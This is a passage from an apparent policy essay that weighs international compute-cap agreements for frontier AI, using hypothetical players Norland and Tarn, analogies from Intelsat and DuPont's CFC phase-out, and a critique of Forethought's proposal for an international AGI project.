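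Other members accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement called for negotiations on permanent terms, which produced a new treaty in 1971. After it took effect in 1973, no member of the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, regardless of its investment. The governors could also pass a decision if all but three of them supported it, whatever their combined share. Each member's investment share was based on its use of the system, and management passed from Comsat to the organisation's own staff over the rest of the 1970s. By the mid-1980s, Comsat's investment share had fallen to about a quarter.

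Comsat had a commercial reason to accept these terms. An international telephone call has two ends, so American satellites needed ground stations and customers abroad. Once Tarn has the chips, it can train a model without foreign help. Norland would have less reason to give up a majority than the United States had in 1971, unless the members controlled chips, equipment or customers that Tarn needed.

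The United States also showed how a leader can create its own competitor. It agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if the Europeans did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. That restriction strengthened the case for Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979.

### A producer that changed its mind: DuPont

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It opposed strict controls for more than a decade after scientists described the danger in 1974. Substitutes would have cost customers more, and DuPont cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed less likely.

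DuPont's position on CFCs shifted in stages. In 1986, an industry group with DuPont as a prominent member accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also feared that Congress might restrict them while their foreign competitors remained unregulated. In early March 1988, months after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol, DuPont's chairman still refused to stop production. Later that month, an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

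Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas CFCs brought in only around 2 percent of DuPont's revenue and the company could sell their replacements. The comparison is still useful because a cap on training would not end the AI developers' business. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training. A developer under a cap could sell more access to permitted models and compete on price or reliability.

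DuPont also changed its mind when regulation was already in place and more was on the way, so its case is weak evidence that the largest producer will volunteer before governments act. It supports the more modest prediction that a leading developer would rather have one rule for all its competitors than a rule that applies only in its home country.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies Intelsat's design to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. Forethought describes the proposal as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong. The proposal assumes that the United States won't join anything it doesn't largely control.

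The United States would therefore receive 52 percent of the equity. Eight other founders (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would share 15 percent. Countries outside the project would receive 10 percent if they kept to its conditions, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies would share in the profits but have no vote, and one or more companies would build the models under contract, so the leading developer would probably become the project's supplier.

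Washington could decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five others. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the second condition, which makes a considerable difference. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and their non-voting shares dropped out of the count, the American share of the votes would be at least:

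52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5 percent

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone. Requiring the founders' consent or setting a cap like Intelsat's would prevent this.

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also divide the encrypted model files among the founders. These safeguards would matter most if the US government tried to seize the project, but it would also be most tempted to disable the switches then.

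Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under supervision. Non-members that stayed below the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would receive part of the profits, access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. Good standing comes closer to non-binding participation than anything in the five treaty proposals compared earlier, because a state gets benefits for its conduct without joining.

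The members would use the procedure for major decisions to decide who is in good standing, so the United States could block any country's admission to that group. The category also suits followers rather than a leader, because if the United States stayed out, the project would lose its main investor and most of its power to reward or exclude anyone.

Forethought argues that partners could offer the United States money, talent and priority access to chip supplies, or threaten to withhold lithography machines or close their markets. It also mentions cyberattacks and war. It admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. That may be right, although a government that believes this also has more reason to keep control of AGI.

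The proposal might make the largest training runs even larger. Forethought wants the project to fund runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. A country that joined a compute agreement to prevent such systems would be paying to build one sooner. Forethought accepts earlier AGI in exchange for more control over its development.

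### If Norland becomes a member

As a full member, Norland would have to license Tarn's large runs and those of the other companies on its territory, which is what the ten governments wanted most. This would bring bound compute to 95 percent. In return, the members could guarantee Norland access to their chips and markets, offer it a large vote and share the cost of inspections.

The agreement would then depend heavily on Norland's government, since Norland would supply 70 of the 95 percentage points of coverage. If it left, coverage would fall back to 25 percent, and no other member could make up the difference. Norland could threaten to leave in every negotiation. It might also accept the treaty only if the members first raised the limit above any run Tarn was planning.

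A voting cap would keep Norland from routinely dominating the other members, and inspectors from several countries would make it harder for Norland's regulator to overlook a breach by its most important company. Neither measure would stop Norland from leaving, so the other members would need to offer benefits they could withdraw and agree in advance how to respond if it gave notice.

### If only Tarn takes part

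Without Norland, the members can still sign a contract with Tarn and set conditions for selling to their residents, as the EU does under its AI Act. Their influence would depend on how much Tarn earned from their customers and how much it needed from their suppliers.

If Tarn rents its chips, the members can also get information from its cloud providers. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Under similar arrangements, Tarn would declare its runs, and its providers would separately declare how many chip-hours they had rented to it. Inspectors could then ask about any large difference between the two totals. The providers would need Tarn's permission to disclose this, so the contract should include it.

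The members could also make their own duties conditional on what Tarn does. For example, they might allow their developers to train up to 10²⁶ FLOP or up to the size of Tarn's largest declared run, whichever is greater. The cap would then not make them fall behind Tarn, and Tarn would know that each time it declared a larger run, everyone else could train at that size too. But Tarn could raise their limit whenever it liked, and a secret run would leave the members bound by a limit that Tarn had already passed. The clause makes sense only if the members can check Tarn's largest runs.

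Norland is the main danger to this arrangement. It could forbid Tarn to share data, take over Tarn's data centres for defence work, or order the company to cut off foreign users, as the United States ordered Anthropic to do with two models in June 2026. Tarn should at least promise that, where the law allows, it will tell the members immediately if such an order prevents it from reporting.

### If neither takes part

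The members would then have information on 25 percent of the world's compute and no legal influence over the rest. They could restrict exports of memory or lithography equipment, close their markets to Tarn's services, or focus on preparing for what Tarn might build.

A restriction on chips works slowly against a developer that already has 40 percent of the world's supply, and it may encourage substitutes. After tighter American controls led to a pause in Nvidia's official exports to China, Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least judging by chip specifications. The controls may still have limited China's total computing power, but they also gave Huawei a protected market.

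Norland could retaliate too. Brookings expects that even a cautious middle-power coalition would provoke American pressure through chip licences, cloud contracts or security relationships. It describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which told governments that they could not sign the Pax Silica declaration and also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. A compute agreement that excluded the United States might fit that description, and several likely members have already signed the declaration.

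Another response is to build a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized economies could develop frontier models together, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They point to five planned European data centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each. Brookings is less optimistic, saying that no group of middle powers can match American spending. It cites Japan's Noetra project as an example of continued dependence, since Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to American jurisdiction.

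A joint project would give the members bargaining power and access to models that Norland couldn't switch off. But to compete with Tarn, they might have to exceed their own cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would add another frontier developer to the race. They could instead keep the project below the cap, for industrial uses that don't require the largest models, and accept that Tarn stays ahead. Meanwhile, they could maintain their reporting system and postpone the cap until it would cover enough of the world's compute.

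### If a rival overtakes Tarn

An agreement written around one named company could become outdated within months. A developer can rise in the rankings by releasing a better model, and a rental contract can shift even a lead in compute. Epoch reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, gaining the use of compute equivalent to about 300,000 H100s without any chips having to move.

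The members could avoid naming Tarn by applying the same terms to every developer with more than a fixed amount of compute, such as 500,000 H100 equivalents. In December 2025 that rule would have covered all five companies in the table. A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely, but members would have to agree on a test, and the available rankings put different companies first. It seems more workable to require reports above a compute threshold and add tests for dangerous skills.

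Once the rival was training in secret, Tarn might also break its own promise and refuse inspections. It may have accepted them because it was comfortably ahead. The members could reduce that risk by making some of Tarn's obligations depend on the rival's conduct. Tarn would report to a small group of inspectors regardless, but would publish sensitive details only if other developers of similar size did the same.

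The outcome also depends on where the rival is based. If it is another company in Norland, the members already know which government to approach and which suppliers matter. If it is in a country allied with none of them, they may have to start again, perhaps with a state that belongs to a competing organisation. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. It would be easier to bring in a leading Chinese developer later if states could take part in both bodies instead of having to choose one.

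### Why would the leader agree?

After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the US lead over China at one to two years and added that a leader doesn't "open it up". On this view, a leader has reason to refuse inspections as well as limits, since inspections would reveal how it got ahead.

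His estimate may be right about chips, where American companies own many times as much computing power as Chinese ones. It fits less well with the four-month average lag of open-weight models, since Chinese companies make some of the strongest. The index may overstate those models' abilities, because developers can prepare for well-known benchmarks, and it doesn't include systems that American companies haven't released. Even so, a government that believed it had a two-year lead could plan to slow down at a point when its rivals had already caught up.

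Norland and Tarn may also reach different answers. A developer that expects to lose first place in a few weeks has little to gain from being the only one free to train, and a common limit would protect it from whoever comes next and save it money. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will grow from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Norland has 70 percent of the world's compute and can expect one of its companies to win even if Tarn doesn't, so it has more reason than Tarn to prefer an open race.

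Norland might change its mind if it came to fear its own systems, a theft of model files or a conflict with a rival more than it valued its lead. The incidents of 2026 gave it examples of why it might fear its own systems. The members can't create these fears, but they can make it easier for Norland to agree by asking for reports first and protecting commercial secrets. The benefits must also make honest participation worthwhile, and chips and test results may not be enough for a country as strong as Norland.

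### Would a limit freeze the lead?

States behind the leader have the opposite worry, that a cap would lock in the lead. If Tarn trained a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP just before a cap of 10²⁶ took effect, no competitor could legally repeat that training run. Forethought acknowledges that its plan lets the United States "entrench its dominance in AI".

Better algorithms would gradually reduce that particular advantage. If they tripled training efficiency each year, as in the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, a competitor could match Tarn's old model within the cap after about 15 months. This assumes the new methods spread beyond the companies that discover them. If Tarn found most of the improvements and kept them secret, its lead could last or even grow.

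A cap on the size of each run also does not limit the number of runs. With 40 percent of the world's chips at the end of 2025, Tarn could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than nine hours, or about 1,000 a year. A developer with 1 percent could complete about 25. Epoch found in earlier work that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments rather than final training runs, and a cap on single runs would not restrict most experiments of that kind.

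The members could add a yearly training limit for each developer, for example 10²⁸ FLOP. This would reduce the number of runs Tarn could do from about 1,000 to 100, while the smaller developer would not be affected. The limit would answer much of the complaint about fairness, but it would give Tarn another reason to refuse. It would also be harder to check, because inspectors would have to distinguish training from customer work on all of Tarn's chips.

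The leader could make a smaller concession by accepting an end date for its privileges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but set no deadline, and other members have complained about the result for decades. Intelsat's founders scheduled talks on permanent terms while Comsat still held its majority. A compute agreement could give Norland a larger vote for the agreement's first five years, then automatically reduce it to a fixed ceiling unless the other members voted to extend the larger vote.
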